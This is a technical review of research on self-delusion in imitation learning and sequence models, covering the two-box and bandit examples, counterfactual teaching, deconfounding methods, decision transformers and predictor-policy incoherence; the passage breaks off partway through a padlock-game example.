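# The later reception of the argument by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues on delusions in sequence models

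## How a sequence model can mistake its own actions for evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items may be words, as in the language models behind chatbots, or a driver's steering movements interleaved with what the driver sees. Engineers fit the model to a large body of recorded sequences, and it then gives a probability for each possible next item.

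A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work can also act, by imitating the expert. It predicts the probabilities of the expert's next action, draws an action from them, carries it out, adds the result to the record, and predicts again. In the simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, the model learns from recorded expert actions without acting during training. This is appealing because nobody has to define a reward or let a half-trained system experiment in the world.

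Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), a group of 19 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in *Shaking the foundations* that a model trained to predict can make a mistake when it is used to act. They considered a model that imitates an expert who knew something the records leave out. If the model feeds its own actions back into its predictions, it will draw false conclusions about that hidden fact, because it treats those actions as evidence of the fact even though they did not depend on it. They called this error auto-suggestive delusion, or self-delusion.

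Pedro Ortega had already made the basic point with Daniel Braun at Cambridge. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a statistician who simulates data from her own model and would never treat the simulation as fresh data. Their 2010 journal paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, built a full control rule on the idea. Markus Kunesch, second author of the 2021 paper, seems not to have returned to the subject. The bibliographies at dblp (to July 2025) and CSAuthors (to December 2025) list later work on moral cognition in artificial agents and on AI tutoring, but no further title on delusions. The 2021 argument is best read as its authors' joint view.

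### Observing an action and setting it

The argument relies on the distinction, from the theory of causation, between what an action causes and what it is only associated with. A latent variable is a fact that shaped the data but does not appear in it, such as what the expert knew. A latent variable that influences both an action and its outcome is a confounder, and it links the two in the data beyond any effect of the action itself.

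Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between conditioning and intervention with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. Someone who finds that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns a little about the season, and through it about the rain, but someone who switches it on for ten minutes learns nothing about the season from doing so. Conditioning, written P(x | a), treats the sprinkler's running time as an observation to update on. Intervention, written P(x | do(a)), treats it as set from outside, so it provides no evidence about its usual causes. The two can therefore lead to different predictions of how slippery the pavement will be.

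### Two boxes and an informed expert

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert learns where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but omit what the expert knew. Here θ is the location of the prize, a is the box opened and o is its contents.

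The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with probability 1. This is correct because an expert who knew the prize was in box 2 would have opened box 2.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it draws one at random, say box 1. The draw is unrelated to the prize's location. But the model learned from records in which box 1 held the prize whenever someone opened it, so it predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there. If it had drawn box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. The correct probability is 1/2 in both cases.

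The error is visible in the formulas for the updated probability of θ once the box is open:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all values of θ turns the products into probabilities.) The formulas differ in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would pick this action if θ were the truth. An action chosen by the expert therefore gives information about θ. But if the model chose the action without access to θ, the action would have been equally likely wherever the prize was, so the term must be omitted. The model still learns from o, the effect of its action.

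The recorded pairs of boxes and contents don't determine which formula applies. If opening a box caused the prize to appear there, certainty after a random choice would be correct. Ruling this out requires knowing that the prize was there before the box was opened, a causal fact that the frequencies don't contain. The formulas also agree when the model can observe θ directly, because the action then adds no information about it.

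Standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward by trial and error, avoids the problem almost by accident, because its notation represents actions as inputs that the agent sets rather than as random events to draw inferences from. The problem arises when designers put actions and observations into one sequence and train a model to predict all of it. Ortega and colleagues raise the same objection to planning methods that condition on a desired goal.

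### Five arms and an imperfect expert

The box example is extreme because the conditioning formula assigns probability zero to a frog, so it gives no answer when one turns up. A second example in the paper has noise throughout, and it shows how the effect of the mistake competes with that of genuine feedback.

The example is a five-armed bandit, which is a set of five slot machines ("arms"), one of which is best. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the other four with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all of this except which arm is best.

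Ortega and colleagues state these probabilities but don't work through a single pull, so the following example is calculated from their numbers. Suppose the imitator initially gives each arm a 1/5 probability of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Under conditioning, the weight for arm 3 is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is the best therefore rises to 0.15 / 0.45, or 1/3, even though the pull failed. Under intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, leaving weights of 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each of the others, and the probability for arm 3 falls to 0.25 / 3.25, or 1/13.

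An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a failure is only three times as likely if the arm is not the best. So when an imitator conditions on its own pulls as if they were an expert's, each pull of an arm at least doubles that arm's odds against any other, whether or not it gives a reward. Only pulls of other arms can lower those odds. Playing longer does not help much, because an imitator that has settled on a wrong arm will pull it about six times in ten. With the paper's numbers, the false evidence from those pulls outweighs the poor rewards, so the imitator's confidence keeps growing on average.

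*Shaking the foundations* prints six runs of twenty pulls, three for the conditioning imitator and three for the intervening one, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run, the conditioning imitator tries arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 for the remaining eighteen pulls, although arm 3 gives a reward only five times in the whole run. In another, it mostly stays with arm 2. In the third, it switches between arms 2 and 1 a few times, then happens to settle on arm 1 and collects fifteen rewards, the most of any run. The intervening imitator explores for longer and finishes on arm 1 all three times. Over 60 pulls each, the intervening imitator collects 32 rewards and the conditioning imitator 27.

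The printed runs, three for each case, are only illustrative, and they are slightly puzzling. Under the stated rule, the imitator never pulls any arm with a probability above 0.6, even when it is certain which arm is best, so eighteen identical pulls in a row should happen at most about once in ten thousand attempts. The runs probably came from a rule that favors the likely best arm more strongly than the stated one. This doesn't affect the one-step calculation, but it is a reason to rely on that calculation rather than on the runs.

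The intervening imitator is in effect using Thompson sampling, a method statisticians already knew. It draws a guess about θ from the current probabilities, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, updates on the result, and repeats. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### Words as actions

A language model's actions are the words it produces. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu. The assistant says cheeseburgers, and the customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues argue that the assistant's own sentence became part of the text it was predicting from, and that it treated the sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

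Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues formalize this mistake with a sequence of four words. The user supplies the first, the model generates the second, the user supplies the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. Let θ stand for whatever the people who write text know, feel or intend but don't put on the page. Ordinary prediction infers θ from all three earlier words. Correct inference would use the user's two words as evidence about θ and leave out the probability of the model's word given θ, while still allowing for the third word to be a reply to the model's word.

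Properly distinguishing a model's own actions from evidence is awkward because each token (a word or piece of a word) would need two versions, one for when the user wrote it and one for when the model did. With two possible tokens, the number of possible three-token histories would rise from 8 to 64. Training would also have to cover both versions of every token, since nobody can know in advance which party will produce it.

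The authors also consider what happens when a model writes a great deal and its output ends up in the web data for the next round of training. Retraining then confirms whatever biases the model had, because the training set now contains false evidence that looks like everyone else's writing.

For language models, the paper demonstrates only the algebra. It contains no measurement on a working language model, and the menu conversation is invented. That conversation fits the theory only loosely, because the assistant also said twice that tacos were on the menu, and by the same reasoning those sentences should have counted as evidence for tacos.

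### Counterfactual teaching and its price

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which changes what the model trains on. The model, or learner, trains on many tasks of one kind, and for each task a random draw fixes θ, which only the expert sees. At every step the learner assigns a probability to each possible action and draws its own action from those probabilities. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The learner's penalty is −log P(expert's action), which is zero if the learner gave that action probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability shrinks toward 0. The action the learner actually took carries no penalty, but the environment responds to that action, and the expert's suggestion is left out of the history. For observations, the learner is trained on ordinary prediction, which is called factual teaching.

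The two-box example shows why this works. Suppose the learner opens box 1 in a thousand training episodes. Because it chose without knowing θ, the prize was in box 1 in about five hundred of them, and a model that fits those episodes will predict the prize with probability 1/2. An appendix to the paper proves that, in general, a sufficiently flexible model that minimises these penalties ends up with the interventional probabilities for both actions and observations.

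This is on-policy training, in which the learner practises on situations its own actions have produced, whereas off-policy training uses only data that others produced. DAgger, an earlier on-policy method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, also asks an expert to label situations the learner has reached, but it deals with learners that drift into unfamiliar situations because they copy the expert imperfectly. Its advantage shrinks as the copying improves. Ortega and colleagues point out that a latent variable, by contrast, leaves a bias that no amount of data or model capacity removes.

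This approach requires an expert who knows θ to say repeatedly what they would do in situations the learner creates. For the fast-food assistant, a person with the menu would have to do this at every turn of every practice conversation.

Most projects have recordings instead, and the method does not work with them. If the expert in a recording pulls arm 2 and the learner draws arm 3, the recording does not show what arm 3 would have paid. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 does not help, because the expert in that recording may have been facing a different θ. In the bandit example, an expert's first pull of any given arm pays out 55% of the time, because experts mostly pull good arms, while a pull by someone who knows nothing about θ pays out 35% of the time (again calculated from the stated probabilities). More recordings would only make the estimate of the 55% more precise.

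To get from one figure to the other, a designer has to make assumptions about the confounder, such as a list of hypotheses about what the expert might have known and how it affected the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build such assumptions into training. Others have since started from this difficulty. For example, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites the paper by Ortega and colleagues for the finding that latent variables harm imitation from recorded trajectories.

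### When the effect is small

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues make fairly modest claims about how often delusions matter. Delusions arise only when there is a latent confounder, and even then the observations may be rich enough to reveal θ. A driver's camera usually shows the road that the driver was reacting to, and a long and specific prompt may reveal most of what its writer wants. In such cases the outside evidence outweighs the false evidence from the model's own actions, and they think the effect "can be reasonably assumed to be negligible". They expect serious trouble when observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect better ones.

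*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) states more exactly that the delusion is small when most of the evidence about the latent variable comes from how the environment behaves, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. It is therefore large when a consistent expert acts in a noisy environment. The bandit is a mild example, since the expert's choice counts for a factor of six and the reward for a factor of three. If the best arm paid out with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05, a failed pull would count against an arm by a factor of nineteen, and an imitator that made the mistake would still abandon a bad arm quickly.

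## Tests in which the expert knows more than the imitator

The six printed runs in the 2021 paper could only illustrate its argument. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, reused the five-armed bandit in 100 trials of 2,000 pulls each. They simplified the feedback from each pull to a signal of "right arm" or "wrong arm" that is sometimes false. They varied how often the signal is false and how often the expert pulls a wrong arm.

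### When an imitator gets stuck

Swamy and colleagues' off-policy imitator corresponds to the conditioning imitator of the 2021 paper, and their on-policy imitator to the intervening one. The on-policy imitator came to match the expert wherever the problem can be solved. (It can't be solved when the signal is false exactly half the time, because the signal then carries no information.) The off-policy imitator matched the expert under some settings and failed under others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it succeeded about 1/5 of the time, no better than guessing. Swamy and colleagues call this latching.

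A short calculation shows where the boundary comes from. Take an expert who pulls the right arm 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. An imitator that conditions on its own pulls will multiply an arm's odds against any other arm by 0.9/0.025, or 36, every time it pulls that arm. Now suppose the arm is wrong and the signal is false 5% of the time. Most pulls return "wrong arm", which divides the odds by 19, and an occasional false "right arm" multiplies them by 19. Over a long run this averages out to dividing by about 14 per pull. Since 36 is more than 14, the false belief grows for as long as the imitator repeats the arm. If the signal were false only 2% of the time, the average division would be by about 42, and the belief would collapse. Over 2,000 pulls even a small difference between the two factors compounds into near certainty one way or the other, which is why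 the switch is so sharp. (Occasional pulls of other arms shift the boundary a little.)

Oddly, a better expert can make a worse imitator, because the imitator then treats each pull as stronger evidence. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, the off-policy imitator coped with a wider range of feedback when the expert was clumsier. Risto Vuorio, Pim de Haan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, where they varied the randomness of the expert and of the payouts. The conditioning imitator kept up with the expert only where the expert's choices were noisier than the environment.

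The bandit learners in Swamy and colleagues' study are exact calculations of the conditioning and intervention formulas, not trained networks. So the simulations show what follows if an imitator conditions on its own actions, but not that training produces such an imitator. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one pull to the next, to clone the expert in the original bandit. They gave it fresh expert data at every update so that it couldn't overfit. Over ten training runs, the network's choices closely matched the conditioning formula, both on the expert's episodes and when it was acting for itself. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary cloning teaches a network the delusion.

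Swamy and colleagues also proved that an on-policy learner's average shortfall in the long run depends only on the errors it still makes late in an episode, multiplied by a constant for how hard mistakes are to repair. The guarantee for an off-policy learner adds up its errors from every step, so the effect of early mistakes may never fade. To show that this can happen, they use a learner walking beside a cliff, whose chance of falling at step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance shrinks toward zero, but the sum of the chances grows without limit, so the learner eventually falls and never recovers. This example involves no hidden fact, so it shows that imitation from recordings is fragile in general, not that delusions make it so. On-policy learners are guaranteed to match the expert only if the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and the learner can recover from the mistakes it makes in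 the meantime.

### When more history makes things worse

Swamy and colleagues then used two simulated running bodies, HalfCheetah (two legs) and Ant (four). Each episode has its own target speed, which the expert knows. In HalfCheetah the imitator sees only whether it is running too fast or too slowly, and in Ant it doesn't see the target for the first 200 steps. They trained imitators on 25 recordings, using either behavioural cloning or the on-policy method DAgger. Some imitators saw only the current state, and others also saw the last five steps.

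Cloning did worse with history than without it on both bodies, even though history contains clues to the target speed. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it ended up predicting the expert's actions better with history than without. This fits the theory, since the last action predicts the next one very well in a recording where the expert holds a steady speed. There is less evidence here than in the bandit test, with four training runs per condition. With only 25 recordings, ordinary drift into unfamiliar situations may also have contributed.

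Driving researchers had been reporting imitators that repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration since 2006, before the 2021 paper. Swamy and colleagues treat this as the same effect, but some of the reported cases may have a different cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes an imitator that sees both the road and the dashboard, and learns to brake whenever the brake light is already on. That imitator could be seeing everything the driver reacted to, but it has learned from the wrong cue. Latching onto past actions is therefore not enough to prove that there is a hidden confounder.

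### Learning without asking the expert

DAgger and counterfactual teaching both fix the problem, but they need an expert available to consult during training. Swamy and colleagues identify counterfactual teaching as equivalent to FORWARD with a logarithmic penalty, an algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of the expert instead. It infers from them what reward the expert seems to be pursuing, then trains the learner to earn that reward by practising in the environment.

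Vuorio and colleagues proposed another method, in which the learner first acts in the environment and a network learns to estimate the hidden fact from what happens. Because the learner chose its actions without knowing the fact, the network learns to rely on how the environment responds. Vuorio and colleagues then use this network to estimate the hidden fact for each of the expert's recordings, and train a policy to copy the expert given that estimate. The finished imitator alternates between updating its estimate and doing what the expert would do if the estimate were right. The expert never has to answer questions, but the learner needs access to the environment.

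They also proved that recordings alone can be enough under a strong assumption called recurrence. It requires infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, in which the hidden fact stays fixed and every combination of situation and action occurs infinitely often. Each recording then shows fully how the environment and the expert behave under one value of the hidden fact. The imitator can compare its own experience with the recordings, give most weight to those whose environment fits best, and copy the experts in them.

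This is consistent with the 2021 paper's warning about recordings. The bandit expert pulls every arm at least 10% of the time, so a long enough recording shows the reward from each arm. The expert in the two-box example never opens the box with the frog, so no number of such recordings would satisfy the assumption. Most real experts are probably closer to the second case, since skill involves leaving most bad options untried.

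In practice the method with exploration worked well. On the bandit it closely matched the intervening imitator, though it took more training than plain cloning. Vuorio and colleagues also tested it on three control tasks:

- In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the controls for two of the engines may be swapped, and only the expert knows whether they are.
- In HalfCheetah, the expert knows the target speed and the imitator gets a noisy hint of whether it is too fast or too slow.
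- In Ant, the expert knows where the goal is and the imitator gets a noisy hint of its direction and distance.

Plain cloning did much worse on all three tasks than an otherwise identical imitator that could see the hidden fact. DAgger quickly approached that imitator's score on each task, and the new method matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. GAIL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, rewards the learner when a network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. It beat cloning on LunarLander but did worse than cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant, even with four times as much data per training step. It also failed on the bandit, because a learner can always maximise GAIL's reward by being perfectly predictable, which the bandit expert is not. Inverse reinforcement learning may solve the problem in theory, but these results suggest it is unlikely to work well in practice.

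Because the training data was unlimited, a shortage of recordings can't explain cloning's failure here. But Vuorio and colleagues deliberately added randomness to the environments so that the imitator would be more likely to rely on the expert's actions as evidence. Their results show that the delusion can seriously harm the performance of trained networks, but not how often an engineer would run into it without looking for it.

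### A demonstration as a prompt

DeepMind encountered the problem while building Gato, a sequence model with 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks, including video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm, by predicting recorded actions. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) present the model in *A Generalist Agent*. Several of them had also worked on the 2021 paper, and the team thanks Pedro Ortega for advice on self-delusion.

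Gato gets no label identifying its task, and some tasks look alike and use the same controls. Reed and colleagues worried that a few unlucky actions could make the model continue as if it were doing a different task, so they began each control episode with part of a successful demonstration of the right one. To prepare the model for this, they put part of another episode, from the same task and source agent, in front of a quarter of its training sequences. They mention counterfactual teaching as another solution but did not try it.

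Prompting the model with a demonstration is a sound idea when the hidden fact is which task it faces, because the demonstration reveals the task and the model's own actions then add little information. It would not help with a fact that changes between episodes of the same task, such as which box holds the prize today. With these prompts, Gato scored above half of the expert's level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, so any remaining delusions did not stop it from working. But Reed and colleagues did not measure delusions, and they used prompts by default in all their control results. In early tests on new environments, prompting brought no significant improvement. They attributed this to Gato's short memory of 1,024 tokens, which sometimes holds only a few moments of a demonstration.

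### Experts who experiment in the open

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied more directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They quote the 2021 paper's statement that an agent cannot, in general, learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone, and offer cases in which it can.

In their simplest experiment, five variables are linked by a causal network that changes every episode. The expert sets each variable in turn to learn its effects, then tries to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The imitator learns only by copying recordings of the expert. In the training episodes variable D never affects variable E, but in the tests D is the main influence on E or lies on the causal path to E. The imitator still discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the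 best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it a game, described in words, in which a hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) determines which object earns a reward. The prompt contained four examples of someone experimenting to find that feature. The answer was always one of the same two features in the examples, and the third in the test. Chinchilla could generalise to the new feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what such a model can do with favourable prompts.

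These results count against the broad claim that passive learners can never acquire causal strategies. They count much less against the 2021 paper, because their expert has no private knowledge. It begins an episode as ignorant as the imitator, then experiments and acts on the results, all of which are in the record. Given that record, its next action doesn't depend on the hidden fact, so the term P(a | θ) drops out of the conditioning formula and the two formulas agree. In the two-box example, such an expert would open a box at random to look inside and then go to whichever box had the prize, which an imitator could copy without any delusion.

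Lampinen and colleagues argue that their tests involve confounding, because the training episodes come from a restricted set of causal networks and the imitator can't see the restriction. That is a hard test of generalisation, but the expert isn't acting on private knowledge. They also say they don't mean to suggest that confounding is harmless for passive learners, and they expect models trained actively, or with corrections like those of Ortega and colleagues, to be more robust. Scientific papers and debugging logs record how someone found something out, so they are much safer to imitate than records of someone who already knew the answer.

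### Noise that even the expert cannot see

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) widen the problem by distinguishing what the expert knows but the imitator doesn't from noise that is hidden from both. In their airline pricing example, the staff who set the profit margin know about seasonal demand, which the data leave out. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know these costs when they set the margin.

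Shao and colleagues remove the noise with an instrument, a quantity related to the cause under study but not to the confounder. Their instrument is the record up to some number of steps ago, before the present noise began. They train a model to simulate how the record would continue from there, and fit the imitator to the simulated continuations. This requires that the noise is simply added to the expert's action and fades within a known number of steps. They acknowledge that the first assumption often fails in healthcare and that data generally can't confirm the second. The method beat cloning and an earlier instrument-based method in their pricing simulation and three simulated bodies, but its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer.

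The method does not remove the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. It is designed to learn the expert's average action given the history, including past actions. Without noise, cloning with history learns exactly this, and such an imitator will latch in the bandit. The paper's guarantee allows for private knowledge that the history fails to reveal, but only as a loss that can grow with the square of the episode's length. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a thesis that develops the same framework, classifies the 2021 delusion as noise hidden from the expert. This seems mistaken, since the expert in the 2021 examples knows the hidden fact and acts on it.

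Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, also consider noise that affects actions over several steps, and add a test for whether a proposed instrument is valid. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, instead assume that the designer can draw a diagram of what causes what, and use it to identify which observations an imitator can safely use. In one of their mazes, wind disturbs a compass and also pushes the robot around, so a naive imitator learns to steer by the compass and hits walls when the wind changes. Their imitators ignore the compass and practise in the environment. They reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods without the diagram stayed near zero. A designer can draw a correct diagram of a simulated maze, but it is hard to imagine one of everything that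 influences what people write.

### What an informed teacher cannot teach

Even a perfect cure for delusions would not teach the learner to seek information it lacks. Suppose a player in the two-box game could pay a small fee to look through a window and see where the prize is. An expert who already knows would never pay. DAgger and counterfactual teaching both train the learner on what such an expert would do, so the learner would never pay to look either, even though it would correctly believe that it doesn't know where the prize is.

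Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, discuss this limit in robotics, where engineers often train an expert that sees the full state of a simulator and then train a robot with ordinary sensors to imitate it. They compared this approach with plain reinforcement learning on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Imitation did worse relative to reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors, because random movements make the hidden state harder to work out from recent observations. They also found that imitating an expert trained with extra motor noise could work better than imitating one trained for the exact conditions of the test.

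The same arrangement has become common in language-model training. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model (the student) writes a solution, and a second copy (the teacher), which can see the correct answer, gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student toward the teacher. This is very close to counterfactual teaching, with the teacher as the informed expert. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one common training objective, the best a student can do is match the teacher's average over everything the teacher might have seen. The gap can be large. Starting from failed partial solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and its student 37%.

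*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports students that became overconfident by picking up the teacher's certainty without its evidence, although averaging over many possible answers should have left them suitably unsure. It attributes this partly to giving teachers information taken from successful solutions. The problem is related to self-delusion but distinct from it, since a student can be overconfident before it has written anything to misread. In *DAPD* (2026), giving the student's side of the comparison matching information reduced the problem, which suggests that the cause is the difference in knowledge rather than a weak teacher. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of these methods, the same private information can hurt models that reason at length before answering but help models trained simply to follow instructions.

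## Decision transformers and agents simulated by predictive models

The imitators described so far copied an expert. A sequence model can also learn from records of good, mediocre and bad play, and then act by predicting which actions usually go with a good result. The best-known model of this kind is the decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones.

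Each step in the records contains the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come in that attempt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the model learns to predict the actions in these sequences. To make it act, the operator fills in a high return-to-go, and the model predicts which action would come next in a record with that return. After each step, the program reduces the return-to-go by the reward just received, and the model predicts again. Unlike most other offline reinforcement learning methods, a decision transformer doesn't estimate how much reward each action leads to on average.

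Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action, where s is the state and R is the requested return:

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R | s, a)

An action is likely if the recorded players often chose it and the requested return often followed. This is a reasonable guide to good play, but it can fail in several ways.

### A request is not evidence

In a brief remark, Ortega and colleagues object to generating actions by conditioning on a target return. The operator chooses the target, so it provides no evidence about the task. But a model that conditions on it will update its beliefs about any latent variable that affects returns.

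For example, suppose half the slot machines in a hall pay out 75% of the time and the other half 25%, and they all look the same. Among recorded plays that paid out, three quarters were on generous machines. Before its first pull, a model asked for a payout will therefore act as if the probability that it is at a generous machine is 3/4, when the correct probability is 1/2. If the model can either play or walk away, this error biases it towards playing.

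This is closely related to self-delusion, but the false evidence comes from the operator's request rather than the model's earlier actions. In both cases, the problem goes away if the model's input specifies which kind of machine it has.

### Luck and skill

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that requesting a return can mislead a model even when nothing about the task is hidden. In their gambling game, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. The third also loses on average. The training data comes from a player who chose among the three at random.

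A third of the attempts that returned exactly 1 used the second action, and selecting for that return leaves out every attempt in which that action lost. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore choose the second action a third of the time and average 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the proportions in the records correctly.

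Paster and colleagues tested a decision transformer on this game, on Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes neglects one column, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The highest possible average score was 1 in each. The decision transformer's best scores were −0.02 on the first game, 0.8 on Connect Four and 0.57 on 2048, although the paper's text gives a much lower figure for Connect Four, at most 0.2. On 2048, using all 5 million frames of data instead of 5% of them made no difference.

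Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded attempts so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. In the gambling game, a group could contain every attempt at the same gamble, wins and losses alike. ESPER labels each attempt with its group's average return, and the operator requests an average instead of a single result. ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. It depends on a good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable.

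Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) take a similar approach in *Dichotomy of Control*. Their method summarises what happened later in each recorded attempt, while penalising any information in the summary about chance events. It then acts on the summary with the highest expected return. They prove that the model's average return will equal this expected return if the model learns perfectly and the records match the environment.

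Yang and colleagues include a two-armed bandit among their tests. In one version, the better arm pays out 90% of the time, but the recorded player pulled it only 10% of the time. The other arm pays out 10% of the time and was pulled 90% of the time. Payouts from each arm therefore make up 9% of all pulls, or half of all payouts. A model asked for a payout picks each arm with probability 1/2, while their method finds the better one.

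Paster and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as a high-level account of delusions and present their own work as a more precise treatment of one case. Yang and colleagues do not cite it. They came to the problem through earlier work on reinforcement learning.

Removing luck would not remove self-delusion. The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that, given what came before, an action has the same chance of each outcome in the records as in reality. This assumption fails when the recorded expert knows something the model does not. In the two-box example from the 2021 paper, the expert finds the prize every time, but a model choosing at random finds it half the time.

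Researchers now seem to accept that return conditioning has these limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the approach finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including a nearly deterministic environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is more positive. It attributes the failures involving luck to operators requesting something other than what they want, such as a return of exactly 1 when they want a high average. When the request matches the goal, conditioning on success cautiously improves on the recorded behaviour. In the two-armed bandit, for example, the recorded player gets a payout 18% of the time and the conditioned model 50%, but always pulling the better arm would give 90%.

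Return conditioning is also limited because the best behaviour may require joining parts of different attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it may fail if no recorded attempt contains the whole path. Newer decision transformers often add the estimates of average reward that the original model left out, or continue training in the environment. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) cites examples of both from 2025 and 2026.

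### Choosing a move for a weaker player

Requesting success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, build directly on the 2021 paper and describe another fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model with this fault chooses each move as if a typical player from its training data were going to make the later moves, so it may avoid a plan that needs several good moves in a row, even though it would make those moves itself.

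They illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond and then playing any heart always loses.

The model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all games are wins that began with a diamond. Another 1/4 of all games are wins that began with a heart. When the operator requests a win, the model starts with a diamond with probability (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4), or 1/3. If it does start with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It wins 2/3 of its games overall, compared with 3/8 for the random players. It would win every game if it chose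 its first move based on how it will play later, rather than on how the random players did.

Douglas and colleagues solve this by letting the model play, keeping the games it wins, and retraining it on those games. In the card game, the model always wins when it starts with a diamond and wins half the time when it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

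They prove that this works for games with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions that end in either success or failure. The starting model must give every action some chance in every state, and each round of retraining must fit the successful games perfectly. At the last step, each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, so the probabilities of worse actions shrink toward zero. As play at the last step improves, the results of earlier actions come to reflect good play afterwards, and the same argument applies to them. In the two-armed bandit, retraining on wins from the model's own pulls would also fix the problem, raising the probability of the better arm from 1/2 to 9/10.

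Retraining can also remove self-delusion, without an expert to consult, if the environment provides real outcomes and the model's choice does not affect the hidden fact. It corrects the model's predictions about the results of its actions but does not give it the expert's knowledge.

### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both faults with small transformers. In their padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches per turn until the setting matches a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five change. The recorded experts know the whole code, so their games always end with the lock opening. A model trained on these games learns to predict success soon after it has flipped the last switches, even though it has no information about the last five digits.

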